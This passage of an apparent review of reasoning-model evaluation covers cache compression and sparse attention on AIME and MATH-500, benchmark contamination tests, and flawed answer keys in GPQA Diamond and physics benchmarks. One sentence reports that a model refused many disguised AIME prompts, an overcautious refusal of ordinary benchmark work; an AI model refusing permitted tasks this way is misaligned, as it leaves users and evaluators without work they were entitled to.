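Both models needed a larger cache for AIME than for MATH-500. The percentage is smaller for AIME because its answers are much longer, not because it is easier to compress.

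In Cai and colleagues' tests, R-KV beat SnapKV, an attention-based method, by as much as 40 points. But in *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) found that the same 8B model, with a cache of 512 tokens, solved only 2% of a MATH-500 sample using R-KV, compared with 41% using a version of SnapKV.

The test conditions explain at least some of this disagreement. *Hold Onto That Thought* used caches of 128 to 512 tokens and stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. Even with its full cache, the 8B model solved 46% of the problems, whereas Lotfi and colleagues measured 89.0% for it on MATH-500, with answers averaging about 4,600 tokens. *Hold Onto That Thought* therefore mostly tested which methods let a model finish quickly with very little memory. It didn't include AIME.

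Both kinds of result leave out the extra time that longer answers take. With a cache of 1,536 tokens, R-KV let a graphics processor generate 287 answers of 16,000 tokens at once instead of 30, and produce about seven times as many tokens per second. But more tokens per second don't help if each answer needs many more tokens. When *AbridgeKV* (2026) tested R-KV on another model, answers were 40% longer than with the full cache at a cache size of 4,096 and 69% longer at 2,048. At the smaller size, 56% of the answers reached the token limit. R-KV used less memory than the full cache but took longer to finish a problem.

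The same paper found that simpler eviction methods lost 7 to 20 points on 60 problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT. Eviction can make a model repeat finished work or get stuck in a loop. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced some of these loops to the deletion of a few entries with unusually large values. With the cache reduced to a quarter of its size, protecting those entries and adding some randomness to the deletions raised average accuracy by more than 4% over the best earlier eviction method.

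The tests also vary in quality. *ForesightKV* (2026) averages 32 runs on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports the share of AIME 2025's 30 problems that a model gets right, which is a much noisier measure if the model attempted each problem only once.

### Changing how the model looks back

A model can also reduce computation by reading less of its cache. Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a 16,000-token answer involves about 128 million comparisons in each layer. A sliding window of 1,000 tokens reduces this to about 16 million. But the question falls outside the window after the first 1,000 tokens of the answer, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers.

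Other forms of sparse attention choose which earlier tokens to read. DeepSeek's V3.2 picks individual tokens with a small scoring component, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse*. If the model keeps the whole cache, it can still read tokens it skipped earlier, but it saves less memory than it would with eviction. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. Long answers are harder for this design because more and more text has to fit into the same space.

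The best-known warning about testing such changes comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with a form of linear attention, but its M2 model went back to using full attention throughout. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's initial training, recalls that the combined design had looked just as good on the standard tests of the time but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. Sun thinks the main obstacle to more efficient attention is that its effect on quality is hard to measure.

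The tests Sun names are MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. They are easier than AIME and GPQA Diamond, and strong models have since come close to the maximum score on them. The story therefore doesn't prove that AIME or GPQA Diamond can miss such a weakness, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a separate experiment, which compares full attention with a version that uses sliding windows in part of the model. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and τ²-Bench tests customer service with tools. The RULER rows show results from before the models' final training, on a task that involves extracting the most common words from a long list.

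| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |

The AIME scores are identical, but the windowed model scored 18 points lower on the longest word lists. This supports the claim that a model can have a deficit that its AIME score doesn't show. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the models could differ by several points in true accuracy and still get equal scores. The results on agent tasks are also mixed, since the windowed model did better on the retail part of τ²-Bench.

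MiniMax found that the windowed versions did significantly worse on tests with more than 32,000 tokens of context. Below that length, the differences were small and favored neither version consistently. The AIME answers in the first section's table averaged between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which may be too short to expose this weakness.

MiniMax is still researching attention mechanisms that need less compute. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes plans to use one again in the company's next model.

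### Length or difficulty?

Difficulty alone could explain why compressed models lose more on AIME than on GSM8K. Suppose compression cuts the odds of solving any problem to a third of what they were, regardless of length. If the model solved a problem 99% of the time, its odds fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, and it now solves the problem 97% of the time. If it solved a problem half the time, its odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 3, and it now solves the problem 25% of the time. The loss is 2 percentage points on the easy problem and 25 on the hard one, even with no build-up of errors.

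Models that don't write long chains of thought also lose more accuracy on harder tests when compressed. Li and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-following models of up to eight billion parameters. When AWQ compressed its weights to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.4% to 79.7% on GSM8K and from 63.3% to 56.0% on the harder MATH test. The 1.5B version lost 7 points on GSM8K and 18 on MATH. The effect therefore doesn't require solutions of tens of thousands of tokens, though even these models usually need somewhat longer solutions for harder problems. The study's AIME results add little because even the best uncompressed model solved only about one problem in nine.

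Changing the length of answers to the same questions is more informative. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu and colleagues forced models to stop early or inserted "wait" to make them continue, and found that compressed models generally gained less from extra reasoning than the originals. They suspect that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. That would explain the result, but it could also be that compressed models are worse at using the extra time.

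Lotfi and colleagues made hesitation words more likely, which lengthened the 1.5B model's answers by up to 445% and lowered its accuracy by up to 34%. The extra text clearly came from this intervention, not from harder questions. But repeated hesitation may reduce accuracy more than steady reasoning of the same length would.

A better experiment would match questions by difficulty. Researchers could select problems that the original model solves about 60% of the time, half with answers of around 4,000 tokens and half with answers of around 16,000. Both models would need to attempt every problem many times. If the compressed model scored 50% on both halves, length would seem to make little difference. If it scored 50% on the short half and 30% on the long half, length would be a plausible cause of the extra 20-point loss.

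The long problems could still differ from the short ones in other ways, so it would help to build a task from identical steps, such as keeping a running total through 50 or 1,000 additions. RULER's word lists already apply this idea to inputs, since the task stays the same while the length changes. Researchers could also switch models partway through an answer. If the compressed model wrote the first 5,000 tokens and the original finished, the result would show how much harm early errors do. The reverse order would show whether a compressed model can continue sound reasoning.

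### What long documents and agent tasks add

The model writes almost all the text in an AIME run, and much of it is repetitive. Cai and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens as the reference solutions and repeated words and word pairs 5 to 7 times as often. In one example, a model returned 13 times to its conclusion about how many students were leaving a class early. Deleting one copy of a result does little harm if several others remain. But a long contract may state an important condition only once, so a model that works well on AIME with a tenth of its cache could still fail to answer a question about the contract.

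Agents must also handle information that arrives while they work, such as error messages or the contents of a file. Their final scores can hide changes too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of four coding models to 4 bits and let them run and revise their programs on OJBench, the harder contest benchmark. They compared each compressed model with its original on the same 115 problems, with three attempts per problem, and treated attempts at the same problem as related when calculating uncertainty.

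None of the models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the largest fell from 13.9% to 10.7% under one method, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real loss of a few points. Under the same method, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, went from 27 successful attempts to 25. The original had solved 17 of its 27 without running any code first, while the compressed version ran code before all 25 of its successes.

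## Fresh and altered questions as a check on memorisation

A score quoted on its own, or compared with an unrelated model's, may reflect memory of the questions as well as ability. Memorisation is less of a problem when a compressed model is compared with its original.

Contamination happens in several ways, the simplest being that test questions are copied into training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that store test problems with their official solutions. Developers gather training text from sites like this, and their filters can miss reworded copies, as DeepSeek has admitted. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. If they train ten versions and release the one with the best AIME 2024 score, they have chosen it partly for its luck on those 30 problems. Balunovic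 and colleagues count this as contamination too.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), a review of 52 tests, says it is generally unknown whether models reach such high scores mainly through ability or contamination. To find out, researchers mainly either give a model questions written after its training or alter old questions so that a remembered answer is wrong. They can also test memory more directly.

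### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu and colleagues gave models only the first part of each question and checked whether they continued it word for word. The table gives the share of questions that two models completed exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
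| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

When given 60% of the text, the Qwen model reproduced the rest of six AIME 2024 problems. It reproduced none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. The columns for 80% are weaker evidence because many AIME problems end with a stock phrase such as "find m + n". That probably explains how both models completed a few of the 2025 problems.

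The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for the Llama model. A model probably could not work out so many answers without the full questions.

This kind of memory can mislead people who study training methods. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, then tried it on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On the new problems, only correct rewards steadily improved scores. They conclude that random rewards had only prompted the model to produce answers it remembered.

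Long sums differ from contest problems in other ways besides being new, so this comparison doesn't settle whether memorisation explains the difference in results. Wu and colleagues also found that the model did much better on MATH-500 without its chat template, and much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. But the completed questions are strong evidence that the model had seen many of the AIME 2024 problems.

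### The 2024 and 2025 exams compared

Few developers let outsiders inspect their training data, so a more general check is to compare a model's scores on an old exam and a new one. A lower score on the new exam could just mean it was harder, so Balunovic and colleagues used students' results to adjust for difficulty.

Suppose a student needed 9 correct answers out of 15 to be in the top tenth in 2025, but 10 out of 15 in 2024. A model that solved 60% of the 2025 problems should then solve about 67% of the 2024 ones. If it solved 80% of the 2024 problems, the extra 13 points would need another explanation, such as contamination.

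Most models scored 10% to 20% above the expected level on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60% above it. QwQ-32B-Preview did far better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one whether the 60% is a relative margin or percentage points, but a relative margin fits the reported scores better. Alibaba itself reported 50% on AIME 2024, which is about 60% more than 31%, and the model scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. A margin of 60 percentage points would require a 2024 score well over 50%.

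The adjustment assumes that the students were equally strong in both years, and that whatever makes an exam harder for students makes it harder for models by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful. Across the contests in MathArena, models averaged 68.6% on number theory but 48.8% on combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement). An exam with more combinatorics could lower models' scores without lowering students'.

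The large number of models above the line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 exam happened to suit models, nearly all of them would be above the line.

Balunovic and colleagues made the same comparison for HMMT, a high school tournament organised by Harvard and MIT students, and found a much smaller discrepancy. HMMT is less well known, so developers are less likely to have trained on its problems. This supports contamination as the explanation for the larger discrepancy on AIME, though the contests differ in other ways.

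Long answers can also lower a score on a newer exam. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. It reached a final answer on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones, and all its final answers on the 2025 exam were correct. The paper concludes that the model scored lower on the new problems because it finished fewer of them, not because it reasoned worse.

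But memory could affect how often a model finishes, because a model that recognises a problem may need far fewer tokens, as the Sonnet model's ten-token answers to two AIME 2025 problems suggested. The paper also reports that the model got 6.6% of its unfinished older problems right and none of its unfinished 2025 ones, and presents this as a sign of partial memorisation. There were only 19 unfinished problems from 2025, so a model with a 6.6% chance on each would get none right about 27% of the time.

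### New problems with old relatives

A new exam can contain problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for problems closely resembling those from 2025. They found similar problems for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem, about the number bases in which 17 divides 97, closely matches a Quora question about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

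Balunovic and colleagues thought this mattered little because most of the eight problems were easy. None is among the last five questions of either AIME paper, so strong models would probably have solved most of them anyway. OpenAI's o1, which came out before the exam, scored 81.7%, or about 24.5 problems out of 30. Even if it had memorised all eight answers, it would still have solved 75% of the other 22 problems. The eight problems could have a larger effect on the score of a weak model that solves only a few problems.

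### LiveCodeBench's date windows

LiveCodeBench's contest dates allow the same kind of check month by month. Testers use only problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. Plotting the scores by month can also reveal a sudden drop at the cutoff.

Jain and colleagues found this pattern in three cases:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter programming model came out in September 2023. Its base version, which had not yet had training to follow instructions, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September.
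- GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff.
- Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

The DeepSeek drop is too large to be chance. LiveCodeBench had about 18 LeetCode problems a month, and a model that could still solve 30% of them would fail all 18 only about one time in 600. The Codestral result is much less certain. Even if it covers all 511 problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, slightly more than the difference.

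GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable drop on the later problems, so a rise in difficulty probably doesn't explain the DeepSeek model's drop. Most models' scores on AtCoder problems, including the DeepSeek model's, were also fairly stable over the whole period. The most likely explanation is therefore that the DeepSeek model was trained on LeetCode problems.

Selecting problems by date protects against contamination only if a model was trained before the newest problems appeared. LiveCodeBench's sixth release stops in April 2025, and researchers were still using it in 2026. If a model's training data runs to the end of 2025, every problem in that release is older than the cutoff, so no choice of dates can provide unseen problems and the release is an ordinary fixed test for that model.

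AIME has new problems only once a year, and they also become less useful for detecting memorisation as they age. Balunovic and colleagues test models within a few days of each contest, which leaves developers little time to train on the problems. A model released ten months later may well have been trained on them and on several written solutions. GPQA Diamond has no new editions, so it can't be checked this way.

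### What changing a question can reveal

Altered questions can check for memorisation regardless of when the originals were published. The invented problem in the first section was to count the whole numbers n from 1 to 900 for which 30 divides n² + n, and the answer was 240. Replacing 30 with 42 and 900 with 840 changes the answer to 160. The same method works, with 7 in place of 5, so a model that understood it would succeed where one that had only memorised "240" would fail.

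Replacing 30 with 60 and keeping the limit at 900 is a deeper change. The original solution relies on n(n + 1) always being even, but now the product must be divisible by 4, which happens only half the time, so the right answer is 120. Someone who applies the old method unchanged will answer 240 again.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made both kinds of change to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the older test of contest mathematics. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students wrote the new versions by hand, changing as few words as possible. The table gives the results for some of the 18 models:

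| Model | Original problems | Same method still works | Old method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of memorisation. Its developers trained it on rewordings of MATH's published training problems. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from that set, but only 7.3% after the simple changes. On problems from outside the set, its score rose slightly after the same changes, from 5.2% to 7.8%.

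The two top-scoring reasoning models did almost as well on altered questions as on the originals when the old method still worked, so remembered answers probably contributed little to their scores. All the models did much worse on the deeper changes, but Huang and colleagues had deliberately made those versions harder. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably also find them more difficult.

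Reading the wrong answers helps separate the two causes. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a talk. The chance that the three are sitting together is 1/12. The new version also requires consecutive speakers to be neighbours, which reduces the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the new version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of those it treated the problem as the original.

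Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and about 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of misplaced habit. The sample is small, but the estimates suggest that most of the drop came from ordinary difficulty.

### Fresh versions of AIME problems

Writing alterations by hand is slow. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn each problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills them with valid values and another that computes the answer. The second program must give the known answer for the original values. The template can then produce many new versions at almost no cost.

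The researchers tested 16 models with five attempts per question:

- On AIME 2024, the average score fell from 84.5% on the originals to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model did worse.
- On AIME 2025, the drop was about half as large.
- On GSM8K, which is widely available but easy for these models, the score rose by 0.35 points.
- On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest on AIME but much less widely available, the score was essentially unchanged.

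The last two results act as controls. If rewriting had made the problems harder or introduced mistakes, scores should have fallen on Beyond-AIME as well. Six auditors with PhDs in technical subjects also solved the new AIME and Beyond-AIME versions and found no wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AIME drops come from familiarity with specific problems. The smaller drop on the 2025 exam fits this, since its problems had been public for less time.

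The controls make this better evidence than a fall in scores alone, but they don't rule out every difference in difficulty. Contest writers often choose numbers that allow a neat solution, and changing the numbers can make that solution impossible. In two of the paper's examples, models relied on a feature of the original solution that no longer held in the new version. A person who had never seen the original could make the same mistake if the new problem appeared to have that feature. AIME problems may also depend on carefully chosen numbers more than Beyond-AIME problems do.

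The confidence intervals for the changes reflect differences between the 16 models, not the choice of problems. With only 30 originals per exam, a few awkward rewrites could account for much of the drop. Giving both versions to students who had seen neither would be a useful further check.

Cheng and colleagues also made harder versions, and had GPT-5 pick the hardest of up to five candidates for each original question. On 14 problems from the 2024 AIME II, this lowered the average score from 84.9% to 58.6%. The lower scores give strong models room to improve again, but the drop doesn't measure memorisation, because the new questions are meant to be harder. The harder versions also need more checking. Auditors initially accepted only 75% of them across all the sources, and repairs raised this to 95%. Without that work, some of the models' apparent failures would have been errors in the answer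 key.

### Disguising a question without changing its mathematics

Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the mathematics of AIME 2024 and 2025 and changing only how the text appeared. For example, it reversed the order of the words or mixed two problems together word by word. The prompt explained how to recover the original.

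GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did well on the disguised prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them. The five open models did worse, with their average accuracy across the 13 disguises falling by up to 54%.

Performance on encoded questions is poor evidence for or against memorisation. A model that decodes a question correctly recovers the original wording and can recognise it. Wrong answers may result from running out of tokens, since decoding uses some of them and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong.

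They also tested the effect of extra text without disguising the problems. Models had to solve several unrelated problems in one answer, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and only the last problem counted. The open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Long stretches of a model's own working can therefore lower its accuracy even when the question is unchanged. This is a reason to compare answer lengths before attributing a drop in accuracy to a failure to recall memorised answers.

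### Consistency across close variants

Close variants can also show how reliable a model is on questions it clearly can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

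The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. At least part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent answers right gets all four right only 89% of the time.

The exam's questions were new, so it doesn't test for contamination. It also can't show how reliable models are on AIME, because 73% of the wrong answers involved understanding images. But the same scoring would suit altered AIME problems. If a model solves every version of a problem, it probably has a dependable method, but if it solves only the published version, it may be relying on memory.

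### How much of the growth memorisation can explain

GPT-4o, from before the rise of long reasoning, scored 11.7% on AIME 2025 in MathArena's tests, and o1, from after it, scored 81.7%, a gain of 70 points. Both models were released before the exam. On AIME 2024, whose questions could have been in either model's training data, OpenAI's figures show a gain of 65 points. The two comparisons didn't use identical test settings or versions of o1. Still, if memorisation had produced most of the improvement, the gain should have been much smaller on the new exam.

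Two other reasoning models released shortly before the 2025 exam also did well on it. DeepSeek's R1 scored 70.0%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% at its high effort setting. R1's score was about 10 points below its AIME 2024 result. Some contamination or a harder exam could explain that drop, but it is too small for memory to be the main source of R1's ability.

The *VeRA* results suggest a rough upper limit on how much familiarity with the problems raised later models' scores. These models averaged about 75 points above GPT-4o's published score on the original AIME 2024 problems. Even if familiarity caused the entire 14-point drop on the new versions, it would account for only about a fifth of that gain. The limit isn't strict, because a model that has learned a problem's method from a published solution can still use it when the numbers change. Balunovic and colleagues raise this objection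 to altered questions in general and therefore prefer entirely new problems.

A model also can't have memorised a result that nobody had found before. Kelly and colleagues cite the example of mathematicians who, with the help of AI, made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Memorisation matters more for ranking models than for explaining how much they have improved. If it adds 5 points to one model's score and 15 to another's, the weaker model can score several points higher. Memorisation can also make a training method look effective when it isn't, as with the small models whose gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025.

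## What experts find when they read the questions and the solutions

Automated marking relies on the stored answer being right, and people who quote the scores often assume that a model that gave the stored answer reasoned soundly. Checking either assumption takes an expert with time to read the questions and solutions.

### Flawed questions in GPQA Diamond

When critics on Twitter pointed out a faulty physics question in GPQA, its lead author, David Rein, replied in the NYU post that there were probably many more, perhaps up to a third of the full collection.

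Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound. The lower figure is the rate of expert agreement on the full collection, after allowing for mistakes that the validators admitted. Diamond should be at least that good because the team kept only questions that passed a further filter. The upper figure assumes that every expert who agreed with the writer had the right reasons. Rein guesses that experts rarely pick the writer's option for a wrong reason, but measuring how often they do would require the writers and validators to talk through every question together.

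A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose 74% of the full collection is sound, and validators choose the writer's answer 65% of the time overall, as they did. If they match the writer on only 25% of the unsound questions, the rate for blind guessing, they must match on about 79% of the sound ones. Keeping only questions that two validators both get "right" then leaves

0.74 × 0.79² = 46.2% sound and 0.26 × 0.25² = 1.6% unsound,

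so about 97% of the surviving questions are sound. But if the writers' mistakes are ones that other experts tend to share, and validators match the writer on half of the unsound questions, the figure falls to 85%. For Diamond, that is the difference between about 7 flawed questions and about 30. The true share is probably towards the upper end, since validators don't notice all their own mistakes and the full collection is therefore likely to be more than 74% sound.

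The physics question that started the argument is the one whose misused term a validator spotted too late. The question attributes Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state, to the state instead of to the process acting on it. Rein adds that one formula also has a wrong coefficient. But a physicist told him that general mathematical requirements still singled out the intended option, so specialists can reliably choose it despite both mistakes.

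### What a score of 96% means if some questions are flawed

Rein argues that the share of sound questions acts as a ceiling. If 74% of a test is sound, a model that improves from 50% to 74% is probably getting better at science, provided that models learn to answer the sound questions first. Any further improvement has to come from choosing the question writer's answer to flawed questions, which partly means predicting the writer's mistakes. Rein thinks this is a useful skill, but a different one from being good at science. On this view, a test with flawed questions can still measure scientific ability, but only up to the ceiling.

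Rein considered Diamond's real ceiling to be well above 74%, and models have since tested that. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about seven questions missed out of 198. If the model answered every sound question correctly, this is how often it must also have matched the key on the flawed ones:

| Share of Diamond that is sound | Flawed questions | Share of flawed questions on which the model matched the key |
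|---|---|---|
| 74% | 51 | 86% |
| 85% | 30 | 75% |
| 90% | 20 | 63% |
| 95% | 10 | 26% |

In the bottom row, a model could reach 96.3% by guessing at random on the flawed questions. In the top row, it would have to choose the writers' answers on most of them. It might manage this because many flaws, like those in the Kraus question, leave the intended answer recognisable. It could also have seen the answers in its training data, since the questions have been public for years. The total score doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it very unlikely that a large share of the questions have keys no sensible solver would choose.

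Comparing the answers of many models can help identify suspicious questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looks for questions on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Stronger models do better on an ordinary hard question but worse on one with a wrong key, because they converge on an answer that the key counts as wrong. Six of the 165 Diamond questions analysed showed this pattern across 114 models. In one, about the amount of silicon in two stars, the key gives about 12.6 and the leading alternative is about 3.9. Another asks which mistakes in genomics are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors. The key lists two and the models tend to choose three, a disagreement that looks more like a matter of judgement than of fact.

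These six keys may be wrong, but no specialist ruled on them. The paper treats them as correct and notes that GPQA's writers designed their wrong options to be tempting. If all six keys were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 192 out of 198, or 97.0%, barely above the current best. On the same leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, two questions behind GPT-6 Astra. That gap could come entirely from how the two models answer a couple of doubtful questions.

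### Errors in other answer keys

Reviews have found many more faults in harder tests. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In programming, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair test, are broken.

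The most detailed audit comes from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers review six physics tests, each person working in their own subfield. GPQA wasn't one of the six. The table gives the reviewers' explanations for apparent errors, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Real model error |
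|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Model errors caused only 19 of the 308 cases, about 6%. A typical faulty question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the quantities in its formula. These quantities have two common definitions, one giving half the value of the other. The formula multiplies the quantities in pairs, so the two possible answers differ by a factor of four.

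On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score was 78.7% of the 116 remaining questions, up from 47.3% of the original 202. The model had about 95 correct answers before the correction and 91 after, so its score rose because questions it was failing were dropped. Dropping them was reasonable if they were faulty. But on this test and three others, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had got wrong in every attempt, so they could not find cases where it got credit for matching a wrong answer key. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one.

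A model's answers can also lead experts to errors in their own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the contributors rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched the model's. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

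An expert who already knows the model's answer might lean toward a correction that agrees with it. But the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so agreement after a fresh derivation is strong evidence for the correction. A bigger worry is that nobody had a reason to recheck problems where the model and the answer key already agreed. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the model and the key could occasionally share a mistake.

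There are reasons to expect fewer such errors in the three tests. Thousands of students work on each AIME, so a wrong official answer would soon attract complaints. LiveCodeBench's contests get similar attention, although checks against its stored outputs wrongly rejected valid answers to four of 100 recent problems. GPQA's multiple-choice format hides some faults that an open question would expose, because the options can clarify a vague question. If the magnetic problem had offered four energies and only one fitted either definition, a solver could have worked out which definition the writer meant.

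### What a correct number leaves untested

Even with a perfect answer key, grading checks only the final answer. In an invented AIME-style problem, the task is to find the most whole numbers you can choose from 1 to 100 so that no two differ by 3. A solver might go up from 1 and take every number that doesn't differ by 3 from one already chosen. That gives 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and so on, for a total of 51 numbers, which is the correct answer.

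But the solver has shown only that 51 is possible, and a proof must also rule out 52. The numbers form three chains (1, 4, 7, …; 2, 5, 8, …; and 3, 6, 9, …), and two neighbours in a chain can't both be chosen. The chains contain 34, 33 and 33 numbers, so at most 17 can be chosen from each, or 51 in total.

The missing step matters because the same shortcut can fail. If no two numbers may differ by 4 or by 7, taking every available number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, then 12, 13, 14, 15, and so on, which is four in every eleven. Choosing 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 and repeating that pattern every eleven numbers gives five. A solver who uses the shortcut without proving it works gets full marks on the first problem and none on the second, and the first score doesn't show that the method is unreliable.

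The physics audit contains a real example of an argument that works only in some cases. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol used the motion of the fragments' centre of mass to relate their landing points. That is valid if the fragments all land at the same moment, but the problem allowed them to land at different times. The same reasoning would have earned full credit on an easier version with simultaneous landings.

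Sound working can also end in a wrong answer. In another problem, all four of the model's attempts correctly found three quantities, 48, 16 and 128. The correct answer was their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals and answered 35/384. Ansari and colleagues found several errors like this, where the physics was right but the model did not calculate the quantity requested. A program gives such a solution no credit, though a marker who reads the working would give it most of the marks.

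People rarely read much of the working behind correct AIME answers, since a single run with 64 attempts per problem produces 1,920 solutions. Yue and colleagues looked for sound reasoning behind rare successes on AIME 2024, but they covered only a handful of problems. Most of the evidence on models' arguments comes from contests that require proofs.

### Proofs in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must justify every step. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on the 2025 problems just after the contest, with human judges who did not know which model had written which proof. Each model wrote 32 proofs for a problem, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. They repeated this four times and averaged the marks. The table compares three of the models' results with their scores on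 that year's AIME:

| Model | AIME 2025 | IMO 2025, points out of 42 | IMO 2025, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 16.0 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 13.3 | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 5.0 | 12% |

GPT-5 was the best of the six but fell short of the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. Even this result depended on choosing among 32 attempts. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection.

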